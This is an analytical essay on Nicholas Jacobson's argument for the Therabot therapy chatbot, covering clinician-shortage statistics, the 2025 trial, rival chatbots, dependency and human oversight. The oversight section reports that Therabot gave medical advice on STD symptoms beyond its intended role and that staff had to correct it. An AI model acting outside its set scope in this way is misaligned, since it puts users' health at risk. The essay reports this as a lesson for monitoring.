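# Nicholas Jacobson's case for AI therapy given the shortage of human clinicians

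## Jacobson's argument from the shortage of clinicians

Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth College, argues that people who need mental health care so far outnumber clinicians that training more clinicians won't be enough to treat them all. He concludes that researchers should build AI systems that deliver therapy, test them in clinical trials, and use them to help the people human therapists don't reach.

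Jacobson is an associate professor at Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine, where his lab has been developing a therapy chatbot, Therabot, since 2019. He leads the project with Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist. Users type about what is troubling them in a smartphone app, and Therabot replies using generative AI, which composes new text instead of choosing from prewritten replies. ChatGPT also uses generative AI, but it is a general-purpose chatbot that its makers did not build or test as a mental health treatment. Jacobson's team fine-tuned Therabot's model, meaning they trained it further on chosen examples to change how it responds. They wrote the examples as conversations between an invented patient and an ideal therapist, using techniques mostly from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment that works on patterns of thought and behavior.

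In 2025, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau, Jacobson and others reported in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* that Therabot users improved more than people still waiting for access. As of August 2026, Therabot was available only in approved research studies, according to Valley News (2026).

### Mood Triggers and the appeal of scale

Jacobson had meant to become a therapist. He told the podcast What's Your Problem?, in *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), that as a graduate student he saw that almost any clinic had a long wait list. As a side project, he wrote an app called Mood Triggers, which asked people how anxious or depressed they felt, tracked things like their sleep, steps and how much they went out, and showed them which habits went with their bad days. He released it in 2015, though Vitals' *Can Apps Help Solve the Mental Health Crisis?*, from a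 Dartmouth magazine, dates the project to 2012. About 50,000 people in more than 100 countries installed it within a year. Jacobson concluded that he had given help to more people in that year than he could have in a whole career as a psychologist.

A therapist who gives 25 sessions a week for 48 weeks a year gives 1,200 sessions a year. Jacobson's benchmark for a full course of in-person therapy is about 16 weeks, so at one session a week that therapist treats about 75 people a year, or 3,000 over a forty-year career. Mood Triggers would match that career if 6% of the people who installed it benefited as much as they would from a course of therapy, which is a small percentage but still a high bar for a mood tracker. Installing an app also doesn't amount to being treated, since nearly all mental health apps lose the vast majority of their users within days, as Jacobson wrote in *An Academic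 Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health*, a set of slides for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medical devices.

He saw generative AI as a way past that problem. On the podcast Depresh Mode (2025), he explained that older apps offered separate modules for depression, anxiety and drinking. When someone drinks at parties to quiet social anxiety, the two problems are connected, and a program that can hold a conversation can treat them together, much as a therapist would.

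### The argument step by step

Jacobson has made the case mostly in interviews and talks. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. The need is vast. In any year about one person in five has an anxiety or depressive disorder, he said in The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson*, an interview with the student newspaper.
2. Most of those people get no treatment, "not a single session in a given year" with a mental health provider.
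3. Training more clinicians cannot close the gap. Ten times as many therapists would still be too few, he told the news agency AFP, as AFP's *US researchers seek to legitimize AI mental health care* (2025) reports.
4. Software can grow to meet the demand, and it is there at any hour. "I think one of the things that doesn't scale well is humans," he said in MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now*, an NPR story.
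5. So researchers should develop software that can treat people, and establish that it is safe and effective before releasing it.

Jacobson qualifies his argument. "There is no replacement for in-person care," he said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, and he used the same words a year later in Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial*. This is a little hard to reconcile with his belief that Therabot is probably already about as effective as a human therapist. When the host of Depresh Mode pressed him on it, Jacobson answered that people who talk about replacement are usually thinking of jobs. He doesn't expect therapists to lose theirs, since unemployment among psychologists has stayed under 1% through recessions. He also expects that many patients will get nothing from a chatbot and will need a person. His qualification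 therefore concerns the care system as a whole, and leaves open whether the software does just as well for a given patient.

Jacobson's essay "The Therabot will see you now" appeared in *Science* in July 2026, after he became one of two finalists for a prize in AI-accelerated research. According to a summary from the Geisel School of Medicine, the essay argues that AI therapy developed to clinical standards could bring personalized, evidence-based care to people at scale. Jacobson writes that he expects it "could lead to a regime change in the field." Such a change would presumably go beyond helping people who have no therapist and alter the rest of the system as well.

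The first three steps determine what Therabot has to be better than. Jacob Goldstein, the host of What's Your Problem?, suggested to Jacobson that the chatbot only needs to be better than nothing, not better than a therapist, and Jacobson agreed. That standard is right for someone whose real alternative is nothing, but too low for someone who would have a therapist if insurance paid properly or more clinicians lived nearby. How many people fall into each group depends on how many clinicians there are, and published figures for that number vary widely.

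### Counting the clinicians

Jacobson usually says there are 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. When a reporter asked, he specified a "mental health provider of any kind" (Tomasi, 2025, *Can AI Chatbots Help With Mental Health Treatment?*). The Mental Health Evolution Podcast's summary of a July 2026 interview with him gives figures of 35 providers per 100,000 people in the best-supplied parts of the United States and one person in three with a mental disorder in a given year. The NPR story gives one clinician for every 340 people.

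"Provider" means a mental health clinician, but the sources don't agree on which professions qualify. Mental Health America's *2024 State of Mental Health in America Report* (2024), from an advocacy group, gives the same figure of 340 people per provider and includes psychiatrists, psychologists, counselors, licensed clinical social workers, marriage and family therapists, and nurses with advanced training in mental health. The ratio has since improved. *Mental Health Progress Stalls at a Crossroads* reports 320 people per provider for 2024, and America's Health Rankings' *Mental Health Providers in United States*, which covers the same professions, reports 362.6 providers per 100,000 people, or one for every 276.

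The figure of 1,600 patients per provider cannot include all of those professions. The United States has about 342 million people. If one in five has an anxiety or depressive disorder, that is about 68 million patients, and 1,600 patients per provider would mean about 43,000 providers. Yet the country has 52,164 psychiatrists alone, according to *State of the Behavioral Health Workforce, 2025* (2025), a federal report from the National Center for Health Workforce Analysis. It also has 104,012 psychologists with doctorates and 154,019 mental health counselors. Either the phrase "of any kind" is wrong or the 1,600 figure uses some other definition, perhaps of who is "available."

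The figure of 35 per 100,000 has a similar problem. It works out to about 120,000 providers nationwide, not far above the number of doctoral psychologists. The podcast summary presents it as the best case, but in Mental Health America's table even the worst-supplied state, Alabama, has one provider for every 800 people, or 125 per 100,000. The podcast's figure must leave out most of the providers Mental Health America counts.

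The middle row of the table adds up the federal report's counts of psychiatrists, doctoral psychologists, psychiatric nurses with advanced training, mental health counselors, and marriage and family therapists, for a total of about 380,000 people. It leaves out the country's 531,223 social workers because that figure includes both therapists and social workers who do other jobs.

| Count | People per provider | Share with a disorder | Patients per provider | After a tenfold increase |
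|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson's 1,600 | about 8,000 | one in five | 1,600 | 160 |
| The Mental Health Evolution Podcast | about 2,860 | one in three | 943 | 94 |
| National Center for Health Workforce Analysis, without social workers | about 900 | one in five | 180 | 18 |
| Mental Health America | 340 | one in five | 68 | 7 |
| America's Health Rankings | 276 | one in five | 55 | 6 |

A full-time therapist can take 75 patients a year. By that measure, Jacobson's remark about ten times as many therapists is true for the first two rows, where each therapist would still have more patients than they could treat after a tenfold increase. For the middle row, the country would need about two and a half times as many clinicians as it has now. By Mental Health America's count, it already has slightly more than enough.

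That last result is fragile. County Health Rankings' *Mental Health Providers* publishes a similar ratio using the federal registry where clinicians record their specialty and address. The registry lists a clinician with six patients the same way as one with sixty. If the average provider on the list gives fewer than 1,088 sessions a year, the surplus disappears. Psychiatrists and nurses who mostly prescribe surely give fewer. The result also depends on the share of people who are ill. If it were one in three, Mental Health America's figure would rise to 113 patients per provider. The federal survey for 2024 found mental illness in 23% of adults, which is much closer to one in five.

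The shortage can also be estimated without the ratios, from the number of people who go without treatment. The National Center for Health Workforce Analysis puts that number at 29.5 million adults in 2024, or 48% of all adults with a mental illness. (This is just short of Jacobson's "most," but he means sessions with a mental health provider, and the survey may count a patient who sees only a family doctor as treated.) Giving all of them a 16-session course within a year would take about 393,000 more full-time therapists, which would roughly double the 380,000 in the middle row. Only 6.1 million of the 29.5 million felt they had an unmet need, and treating just those would take about 81,000 more therapists.

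So the tenfold claim looks too strong, but the third step of the argument holds without it. Nobody is about to train 393,000 therapists, and federal projections show that, on present trends, the supply of psychologists in 2038 will meet 48% of demand, that of adult psychiatrists 50% and that of mental health counselors 55%. A shortfall of about half is serious, but ordinary health policy might reduce it, and saying that "ten times as many would be too few" tends to discourage people from trying.

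The 23 million untreated adults who reported no unmet need don't think they need a clinician, so having more clinicians would do little for them. Software might do more if embarrassment is what keeps them away. Mental Health America reports that among teenagers with depression who wanted treatment and didn't get it, 87% said they felt they should have handled it on their own, and 60% worried about what people would think or say. Jacobson thinks Therabot's users felt comfortable with it because a bot won't judge them. If he is right, this is an argument for AI therapy that doesn't depend on the number of clinicians.

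### Pay, insurance and place

Massachusetts has more mental health providers for its population than any other state, one for every 140 people. If one person in five is a patient, that is 28 patients per provider. But Inseparable, another advocacy group, reports in *Millions of Americans Locked Out of Mental Health Care* that patients there go outside their insurance network 14.1 times as often for mental health care as for medical treatment, the widest such gap in the country. The gap is nearly as wide in Maine and Rhode Island, which are also well supplied. Patients in these states have trouble reaching the available clinicians through their insurance.

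The strongest rival to Jacobson's diagnosis is that much of the apparent shortage of clinicians comes from how insurers pay them and where they work. The American Psychological Association surveyed 853 psychologists in September 2024, and 82% of those who refused insurance named low payment as a reason, Axios reported in *A third of psychologists won't take insurance* (2024). Nearly half of this group used to accept it. According to Valley News, the association's 2025 survey found that more than a third of psychologists took no insurance, nearly half had no openings for new patients, and 40% kept a waitlist. Among adults with a mental illness who felt an unmet need, 65% named cost as a main reason for going without care.

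The shortage is worse in some places than in others. If one person in five is mentally ill, a state needs one provider for every 375 people to treat everyone who is ill, by Mental Health America's broad count of providers. Twenty-one states fall short of that, including Texas and Florida. In 2021, 45% of rural counties had no psychologist, compared with 16% of urban counties. About 137 million Americans live in areas that the government designates as short of mental health professionals.

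There are also signs that care doesn't go to the people who need it most. SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency that runs the survey on mental illness, found that 21.6% of adults received mental health treatment in 2025, according to the American Hospital Association's *SAMHSA finds declines in use of alcohol, drugs in latest annual survey*. That is nearly as large as the share who were ill the year before, but only about half of the ill got treatment, or some 12% of all adults. Based on both years' figures, perhaps four in ten of the people in treatment had no diagnosable illness at the time. Many of them may be well because of the treatment, so this is not strong evidence that care is going to the wrong people.

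People who hold the rival view want different remedies. In a paper for the Brookings Institution, Glied and Aguilar (2023) propose making better use of the whole range of existing providers, in teams that include peer supporters and community health workers, with payment rules that support this. Inseparable wants higher pay for clinicians, easier licensing and more telehealth.

This would probably still leave quite a lot for software to do. When a psychologist with a full schedule starts to accept insurance, some patients who couldn't pay before get in, while some who could pay have to wait. That may well be fairer, but it treats no more people. Better pay would add capacity by keeping clinicians from quitting and drawing new ones in, but more slowly than a chatbot, which adds it directly. However, about half of psychologists have openings, so some of the gap is a matter of matching patients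 to clinicians they can afford. Jacobson also expects Therabot to need revenue to keep its servers on and some people to supervise it, so the question of who pays applies to software too.

### Who would be left with the software

If a chatbot costs less than a therapist, the people most likely to end up using it are those who can't afford anything else. AFP reports that the Dartmouth team has considered a nonprofit to bring digital therapy to people who cannot afford conventional in-person care. The intention is generous, but poor people would get a chatbot while better-off people saw a human therapist. A deeper worry is that insurers and states will have less reason to pay for therapists if they can point to a chatbot.

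Some of this sorting has already begun. In *It happened to be the perfect thing*, an interview study of people who use generative AI chatbots for their mental health, many participants had turned to chatbots because therapy cost too much, was unavailable or hadn't helped. According to the Center for Justice Innovation's *The Good-Enough Therapy Bot?*, chatbots and digital coaching tools have also reached prison tablets and probation apps faster than anyone has set standards for them. Prisoners who are given these tools can't easily ask for a therapist instead.

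Jacobson answers that he wants to provide "a good treatment for folks that don't have anything." Refusing them Therabot on grounds of equality would leave them with nothing and would not increase the number of therapists. He also objects to a rule that only clinicians could prescribe such software, because people without a clinician could not get it. Jurblum and Selzer (2024), in *Potential promises and perils of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, also see a gain for distributive justice in AI therapy, but warn that it could do significant harm without adequate quality control.

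A better reply, based on Jacobson's FDA slides, is that the lower tier already exists. Jacobson estimates that roughly half of people with mental health conditions use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, for support. A poor patient's choice is then often between an untested chatbot and a tested one, and it is hard to see who gains from withholding the tested one.

That answer is convincing about the present, but it doesn't stop an insurer from later cutting its payments to therapists, and Jacobson's claim that humans will always be a large part of care is only a forecast. It also doesn't address the many patients who, by his own account, won't benefit from Therabot but would benefit from a human provider. Patients with money can see a therapist if the chatbot doesn't help, but those who used it because no therapist was available will be back on the waitlist unless whoever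 pays for the software also pays for them to see a therapist sooner.

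## What the Therabot trial shows for people without a therapist

The evidence that Therabot helps people comes from one randomized trial. Jacobson's team had spent more than four years on the software and discarded two earlier models before the trial began.

### How the team built Therabot

Jacobson's team trained its first model on hundreds of thousands of conversations from online peer-support forums, because studies of networks such as those for cancer survivors had found that hearing from people with the same problem helps. But the model learned to write like the people on the forums. Jacobson recalled on What's Your Problem? that when the team entered "I'm feeling depressed" and asked what to do, the model replied that it struggled to get out of bed and wanted its life to be over.

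The second model learned from thousands of psychotherapy training videos. It answered the same message with "mm hmm," which can be the right response from a therapist in person but is useless in a text chat. Within about five exchanges, it would often trace the user's problems to their parents. Clinicians were happy with about one reply in ten.

The team wrote its own training conversations. Its members went chapter by chapter through treatment manuals that had done well in clinical trials and built dialogues around the CBT techniques that would work in a chat. A second member reviewed every dialogue before the model trained on it. About 100 people put more than 100,000 hours into the project. Jacobson said on the podcast that the share of good replies rose to about 90%, while in the slides he prepared for the FDA it rose from under 15% to over 85%. Both figures come from clinicians' ratings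 of simulated conversations, so they show that the model did what its makers wanted, but not that patients get better. The team then spent two years looking for dangerous replies, such as helping someone with an eating disorder lose weight, and writing new examples to correct them.

Accounts differ on whether the team also built the underlying language model. The trial paper describes a model "fine-tuned on expert-curated mental health dialogues," as quoted in National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, and fine-tuning starts from an existing model. In *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, Jacobson told Hepburn that the trial used Falcon and Llama 2, both openly available models from 2023. Valley News, paraphrasing Heinz, reported that the team trained its own model from scratch. The newspaper probably confused the model with the dialogues, which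 the team did create from scratch.

How long the trial's results stay valid depends on how much Therabot changes. Jacobson told Hepburn that the team keeps moving to newer models, so any Therabot that reaches the public will differ from the one in the trial. He expects it to behave much the same because the training dialogues stay the same. This prediction seems plausible, at least for Therabot's style of therapy.

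### The 2025 trial

The researchers recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Jacobson said on the podcast that participants qualified by screening positive on questions about their symptoms, although Dartmouth describes them as diagnosed. They had clinical levels of depression or generalized anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems. According to *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, the people in the eating disorder group did not yet have an established disorder.

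Researchers randomly assigned 106 people to use Therabot immediately and 104 to a waitlist to receive it after the trial. The app prompted its users to start a conversation every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for four more. Participants rated their own symptoms on questionnaires, and only seven dropped out.

| Symptoms | Effect size at four weeks | Effect size at eight weeks | Average reduction among Therabot users |
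|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.85 | 0.90 | 51% |
| Generalized anxiety | 0.84 | 0.79 | 31% |
| Concerns about weight and body image | 0.82 | 0.63 | 19% |

The effect size, d, is the gap between the two groups' average outcomes, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely individual outcomes spread around the average. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.9 means the average Therabot user did better than about 82% of people on the waitlist. With no effect, that figure would be 50%. Researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large.

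The raw scores look more modest. On the depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 27, Therabot users improved by 6.13 points after four weeks and 7.93 after eight, according to National Elf Service. The waitlist group improved by 2.63 and 4.22. Dividing the eight-week gap of 3.71 points by the standard deviation of individual changes, about 6, gives a d of 0.62. To get 0.90, the researchers must have divided by a spread of about 4.1 points. That may be the spread of scores at the start of the trial, which would be narrow because people with mild symptoms couldn't join. Both methods are legitimate, but with a d of 0.62 the average user does better than about 73% of the waitlist group instead of 82%.

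The 51% reduction in depression compares Therabot users with themselves eight weeks earlier. If a drop of 7.93 points is 51%, they started at about 15.5. Assuming the waitlist group started at the same level, its symptoms fell by about 27% without the chatbot, which is more than half of the improvement seen in Therabot users. This is common in trials, because people tend to sign up when they feel especially bad and many feel better a few weeks later. Therabot itself accounts for the remaining 24 percentage points. That is still worthwhile, because the average Therabot user improved by more than the five points considered clinically meaningful on this questionnaire, while the average person on the waitlist did not.

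People also used the app, which most mental health software fails to get them to do. According to a summary by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, 95% of those with access interacted with Therabot, and on average they sent 260 messages, used it on 24 days and spent 6.18 hours with it. Jacobson equates that with about eight therapy sessions. Daily prompts and knowing they were in a study presumably led them to use it more.

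The researchers also measured therapeutic alliance, the trust and shared purpose between patient and therapist. Users rated their alliance with Therabot 3.59 on average (standard deviation 1.27), close to what outpatients report about human therapists. Jacobson suspects that this bond is one reason Therabot worked. The trial can't confirm this, because people who are getting better may feel closer to whatever they think is helping.

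### What a waitlist can show

Jacobson used a waitlist as the comparison because he accepts the "better than nothing" standard. He said on the podcast that a first trial should establish how the treatment compares with "the absence of anything." Therabot did better than the waitlist. An official of the American Psychological Association told NPR, in the story carried by MPR News, that Therabot was "demonstrating some efficacy and safety."

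Torous and Cipriani, psychiatrists at Harvard and Oxford, take a harsher view in *A Paradigm Shift in Progress* (2025). They write that "almost anything is superior to a waitlist control," so a study that uses one "can establish feasibility but not efficacy." They also quote the editor of the journal that published the trial, who likened it to a "GPT 1.0" moment, meaning that it was an early prototype and not comparable to the arrival of GPT-4.

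Comparing a treatment with a waitlist can make it look better than it is, for several reasons. People who expect treatment in two months may put off other steps, such as calling a friend or starting to exercise, and so do worse than people who expect no treatment. Participants also knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so hope may have improved the Therabot group's scores and disappointment may have worsened the waitlist group's. The Therabot users also got more attention, although the researchers tried to keep contact with the two groups equal. And talking about one's problems usually helps, "even if they're talking to a friend, a pet, or their journal," as the psychologist Linda Michaels wrote in *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, a letter in MindSite News.

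Only some of these problems count against Jacobson's argument. If waiting held people back, or if users reported more improvement than they felt, then Therabot helps less than the trial suggests. But if users felt better just because they had somewhere to put their worries, the benefit is real, and a person without a therapist has no reason to turn it down. Torous and Cipriani more or less grant this when they say that a therapy chatbot would still be impressive if it did only as well as a "digital placebo," perhaps a chatbot that discusses the weather.

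"Feasibility but not efficacy" also seems too strong. Because access to Therabot was assigned at random, the extra improvement in reported symptoms is good evidence that access helped. The trial doesn't show whether the improvement came from the CBT or the companionship.

That gap is more of a problem for Jacobson than the word "nothing" suggests, because his case for purpose-built AI therapy depends on the 100,000 hours of expert work having produced something that ChatGPT doesn't already provide. Many people already use general-purpose chatbots for support, and a comparison with a waitlist shows little about what Therabot would add for them. A waitlist was a better stand-in for going without a therapist in 2019, when the project began, than it is now.

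Michaels also objects that Therabot's developers ran the trial. Participants filled in the questionnaires themselves, which limits how far the researchers could have swayed the scores, but developers still choose the comparison and the analysis, so a trial by an independent team would be more convincing. She also argues that people want therapy to help them understand themselves and improve their relationships, as well as reduce their symptoms. The trial's main outcomes don't cover self-understanding or relationships.

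### Is Therabot as good as a therapist?

In Dartmouth's announcement, Jacobson called the trial's results comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy." He believes Therabot matches human therapists because trials of human therapists found effects of similar size.

Similar effect sizes in separate trials are weak evidence that the treatments work equally well. An effect size depends on what the comparison group got, how ill the participants were and even which standard deviation the researchers divided by, as the two figures for depression show. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 users of Ash, a therapy chatbot from Slingshot AI, and found that depression fell by a d of 0.93 in ten weeks. The study had no control group, so the 0.93 includes whatever improvement would have happened anyway, which makes its similarity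 to Therabot's 0.90 misleading. It also classed 57% of users as non-responders.

Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, argues that only a head-to-head trial, ideally a non-inferiority trial, can settle whether the two are comparable. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide beforehand how much worse the chatbot may be and then test whether any shortfall is smaller than that. Kabrel also wants six to twelve months of follow-up, because therapy is supposed to prevent relapse and the Therabot trial ended after eight weeks. Kabrel further doubts that a good average score for the alliance shows a chatbot can repair the relationship after a misunderstanding or a burst of anger, which is much of a therapist's work.

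Jacobson's team plans a trial comparing Therabot directly with human therapists. Until there are results, his belief that Therabot matches them is only a reasonable hypothesis. His argument from the shortage doesn't depend on that belief, at least for patients who wouldn't otherwise see a therapist.

### Whether the participants resemble the people who go without care

Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were not taking medication or getting any other treatment, so in this respect most of them resembled the people Jacobson wants to reach. Kabrel objects that people recruited on social media differ from typical psychotherapy patients, but those patients already have a therapist.

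In other respects, the participants are a poor match for people without a therapist. About 60% had at least a bachelor's degree, far above the share among American adults, and National Elf Service suggests that the sample was probably also better off than average. Yet cost is the main barrier for many people who feel they need care and don't get it. The participants had also answered an advertisement for a study of an AI therapist, which suggests that they knew they had a problem and didn't mind discussing it with software. Most untreated adults with a mental illness report no unmet need for care, so it is hard to say whether they would use Therabot or what it would do for them.

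### Trials of other therapy chatbots

The Therabot trial did not compare Therabot with a general chatbot, but a trial of another app, ChatMind, included that comparison. ChatMind uses generative AI and is based on solution-focused therapy, which steers users toward small practical steps. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 147 adults to ChatMind, ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks. The ChatMind and ChatGPT groups both improved more on the main depression questionnaire than the group with no intervention, and by almost the same amount. Neither chatbot made a significant difference to anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. In the ChatGPT group, 62% finished all nine conversations, compared with 39% of the ChatMind group.

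| Chatbot | Compared with | Effect on depression (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waitlist | 0.90 |
| ChatMind | No intervention | 0.47 |
| ChatGPT | No intervention | 0.44 |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT | 0.03 |
| CBT chatbots, ten studies combined | Control groups | 0.40 |
| Ash | The same users before they started | 0.93 |

This result counts against the view that a chatbot has to be built for therapy in order to help, but it isn't decisive. The trial was a small pilot that could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two chatbots, and its participants were not seeking treatment. ChatMind also relies on prompts and special software around a general model, and Jacobson has long argued that such instructions are a poor substitute for fine-tuning. A fair test of his view would compare Therabot itself with ChatGPT.

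Two smaller trials also used general chatbots as a comparison. In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 45 students a chatbot built to teach mindfulness skills, a general-purpose chatbot or a plain web page. Adherence was 71% with the specialized chatbot, 53% with the web page and 42% with the general chatbot. This hints that specialized design keeps people practicing, though the study doesn't establish any clinical benefit. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025) assigned 60 participants in a trial with Afghan women to GPT-4, GPT-4 with instructions to listen supportively, or a waiting list. Symptoms fell more when the chatbot's language was closer to the user's own. If that link is causal, part of the benefit may come from how a chatbot talks, which is easy to change with a prompt.

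Chatbots don't always help. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, describes a trial among women during and after pregnancy. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, covers what appears to be the same trial and reports no reduction in symptoms over a year. A general health chatbot differs from Therabot, but the result is a reason not to assume that any friendly software will help, or that a benefit at eight weeks will last.

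Therabot's effect on anxiety is the largest puzzle. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined eight studies with 1,161 participants and found practically no effect on anxiety, with a d of 0.03 and a margin of error reaching no higher than 0.15. Therabot's d at four weeks was 0.84, and the bottom of its margin of error was 0.38. Therabot may treat anxiety better than other chatbots. Its participants may also have had more room to improve, or comparing them with people on a waitlist may have made the effect look larger. A second trial with an active comparison group would help distinguish these explanations.

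Jacobson warns against applying his results to other products. He said on the podcast that many companies take a general model, tell it to act like a therapist and change nothing else. He called the result "move fast and break people," and said his team had tested many such models and found them unsafe. The ChatMind trial had 60 people using ChatGPT for three weeks and would be unlikely to reveal a rare but dangerous reply, so it doesn't contradict him on safety. But it suggests that ordinary users of an untested chatbot may feel somewhat less depressed. For many people without a therapist, Therabot's advantage may therefore be more in avoiding harm than in relieving symptoms.

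## Round-the-clock care and the human oversight it needs

A human therapist usually sees a patient for about an hour a week. Therabot's users could write to it at any time, and Jacobson said on What's Your Problem? that people who had trouble sleeping often did so in the middle of the night. Dartmouth also reported more use at times when people tend to feel unwell, though neither source gives hourly figures.

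Heinz also sees an advantage during the day. CBT often includes exposure, in which patients face something they fear in small steps, and they usually have to practice alone between sessions. Heinz told Valley News that a chatbot could accompany patients and guide them through this practice. Jacobson would like to connect Therabot to data from phones and wearable devices, so that it could bring up several nights of poor sleep or a week spent indoors before the user mentioned it.

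### Attachment and dependency

Jacobson had expected users to treat Therabot as a tool, and was surprised that some wrote to it just to check in. He welcomes their attachment to it. In his interview with Hepburn, he said that people could benefit from Therabot only if they trusted it and formed some attachment to it, because the bond between patient and therapist is the best-studied explanation of how therapy works.

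He distinguishes this bond from the kind people form with companion chatbots, which may return a user's affection. His team trained Therabot to keep a therapist's neutral role. If a user says "I love you," Therabot should ask what makes them feel that way rather than say it back. Jacobson saw no sign of problematic use in the trial, and he thinks therapy itself discourages it because a good session is tiring.

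Dominic Candido, a psychologist with 35 years of experience who was not involved in the project, praises Therabot's basis in CBT but is less comfortable with constant access. He told Valley News that it is also "unfettered access" and could make people dependent on the tool. He deliberately limits his own availability, saying he is "available for emergencies, but not to ask a question."

Heinz accepts that there is a risk of dependence, though he said it comes up in human therapy as well. He said that some users had formed an alliance with Therabot and "were disappointed for the trial to end," and that his team ends each study with a formal hand-off. The team also tries to limit dependence by giving Therabot a cartoonish face so that nobody mistakes it for a person, and Heinz said they never optimize it for engagement for its own sake.

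The average user in the trial doesn't seem dependent, having used the app for six hours over 24 days, or about 15 minutes on each day of use. But a few users could have been dependent without raising the average much. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health lists outcomes for symptoms, alliance, engagement and satisfaction. None of these measures dependency, though high engagement could be a sign of it.

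Users' disappointment is hard to interpret, because people are also sorry to lose something that helps them. The hand-off may matter more. A trial has an end date, and a therapist normally works toward the point where the patient can stop, but a public app could stay on someone's phone for years. Jacobson's advice about sleep also gives Candido some support. When the host of What's Your Problem? said he wakes up at night, Jacobson told him to set aside time during the day for worrying and not to do it in bed. An app that answers at 3 a.m. makes it easy to worry in bed.

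Someone without a therapist can't save a question for the next appointment, as Candido's patients can. Some dependency may be worth accepting for that person, but it would help to know how common it is.

### What the staff did during the trial

Constant access also means a conversation can go wrong at any hour. As Heinz put it, "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back."

To deal with this, Jacobson read every message to and from Therabot for the first half of the trial, usually within about an hour, and didn't get much sleep. Other members of the team read them too. The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* calls Therabot's human oversight the most rigorous of the systems it covers. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring.

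Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had said. Jacobson said Therabot had responded appropriately in the crisis cases, and staff contacted the users to make sure they had more support. The corrections came from a problem the team hadn't foreseen. Several users described symptoms of a sexually transmitted disease and asked how to treat it, and Therabot advised them instead of sending them to a doctor. Jacobson thought the advice was fairly reasonable, but the team didn't want Therabot giving it and told those users to see a doctor.

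That makes 28 interventions among 106 users, or about 264 per 1,000 users over the trial. At the same rate, a million users would need about 264,000 interventions. This is only an illustration, because with so few events the true rate could easily be as low as 175 per 1,000 or as high as 380, and one user may account for several interventions.

Most of the staff's work, however, was reading. About 100 people sent an average of 260 messages each, so the staff read some 26,000 messages, plus Therabot's replies, and found 28 occasions to act.

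To estimate roughly how much this matters for scale, suppose a clinician has 1,200 hours a year for patients or transcripts, the same as the full-time therapist who treats 75 people. Reading one exchange takes about 20 seconds, a quarter of the time the user spent on it, and each intervention takes half an hour.

| Clinician's task | Time per person | People covered in a year | Clinicians needed for 29.5 million untreated adults |
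|---|---|---|---|
| Giving 16 sessions of therapy | 16 hours | 75 | 393,000 |
| Reading every message | about 1.5 hours | about 780 | about 38,000 |
| Handling only the cases that need a person | about 8 minutes | about 9,100 | about 3,200 |

A clinician who read every message could still cover about ten times as many people as one providing therapy, which would be a big improvement on the present system. Covering nights and weekends would take more staff than the table shows. To reach 9,100 people per clinician, software has to find the right cases without a person reading the rest.

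### Jacobson's plan for lighter oversight

Jacobson has in mind a set of risk classifiers, models that estimate from each message how much danger the user is in. Some are supposed to distinguish a clear intention to die soon from thoughts of death with no intent to act, which are common among psychiatric patients. Others check for signs of self-harm, violence, substance use and dangerous eating disorder behavior.

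When a classifier detects a serious risk, a red button flashes in the app, and the user can press it to reach 911, the 988 crisis line or a crisis text service. The system also pages the staff, who read the messages and contact the user directly.

Therabot keeps talking with users who mention suicide. Some chatbots shut down the conversation at that point, but Jacobson's team decided against this because a person who will talk to Therabot may refuse to call a hotline. He would "rather not withhold a resource that they are willing to engage with." The review *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* offers some support for his choice. It describes a study in which safety guardrails harmed users by ending conversations at critical moments.

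Jacobson expects staff to read fewer conversations as the evidence for the classifiers grows. He said on What's Your Problem? that public use would involve "decreasing levels of oversight relative to these trials, but not an absence of oversight." Staff would see the conversations that the software flagged. Heinz has put more emphasis on the present limits, saying after the trial that no generative AI was ready to operate fully on its own in mental health and that a study team must be able to step in, "possibly right away."

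The plan depends on how many dangerous messages the classifiers miss. Jacobson told Hepburn that they have worked "exceptionally well," but he gave no figures, and the team doesn't appear to have published any. Since staff read everything in the trial, the team should be able to check how many of the 15 safety cases the classifiers would have caught. But 15 cases are too few to settle the matter, because a classifier that misses nearly one case in five could still catch all 15.

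The 13 corrections are a different problem, because a classifier that detects suicidal users won't flag Therabot's advice about a sexually transmitted disease. The team can now add a check for medical advice, but it learned of the problem because people were reading the conversations. If they read less, the team will find it harder to discover mistakes that nobody predicted. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would catch common errors with little staff time, though it would probably miss rare ones.

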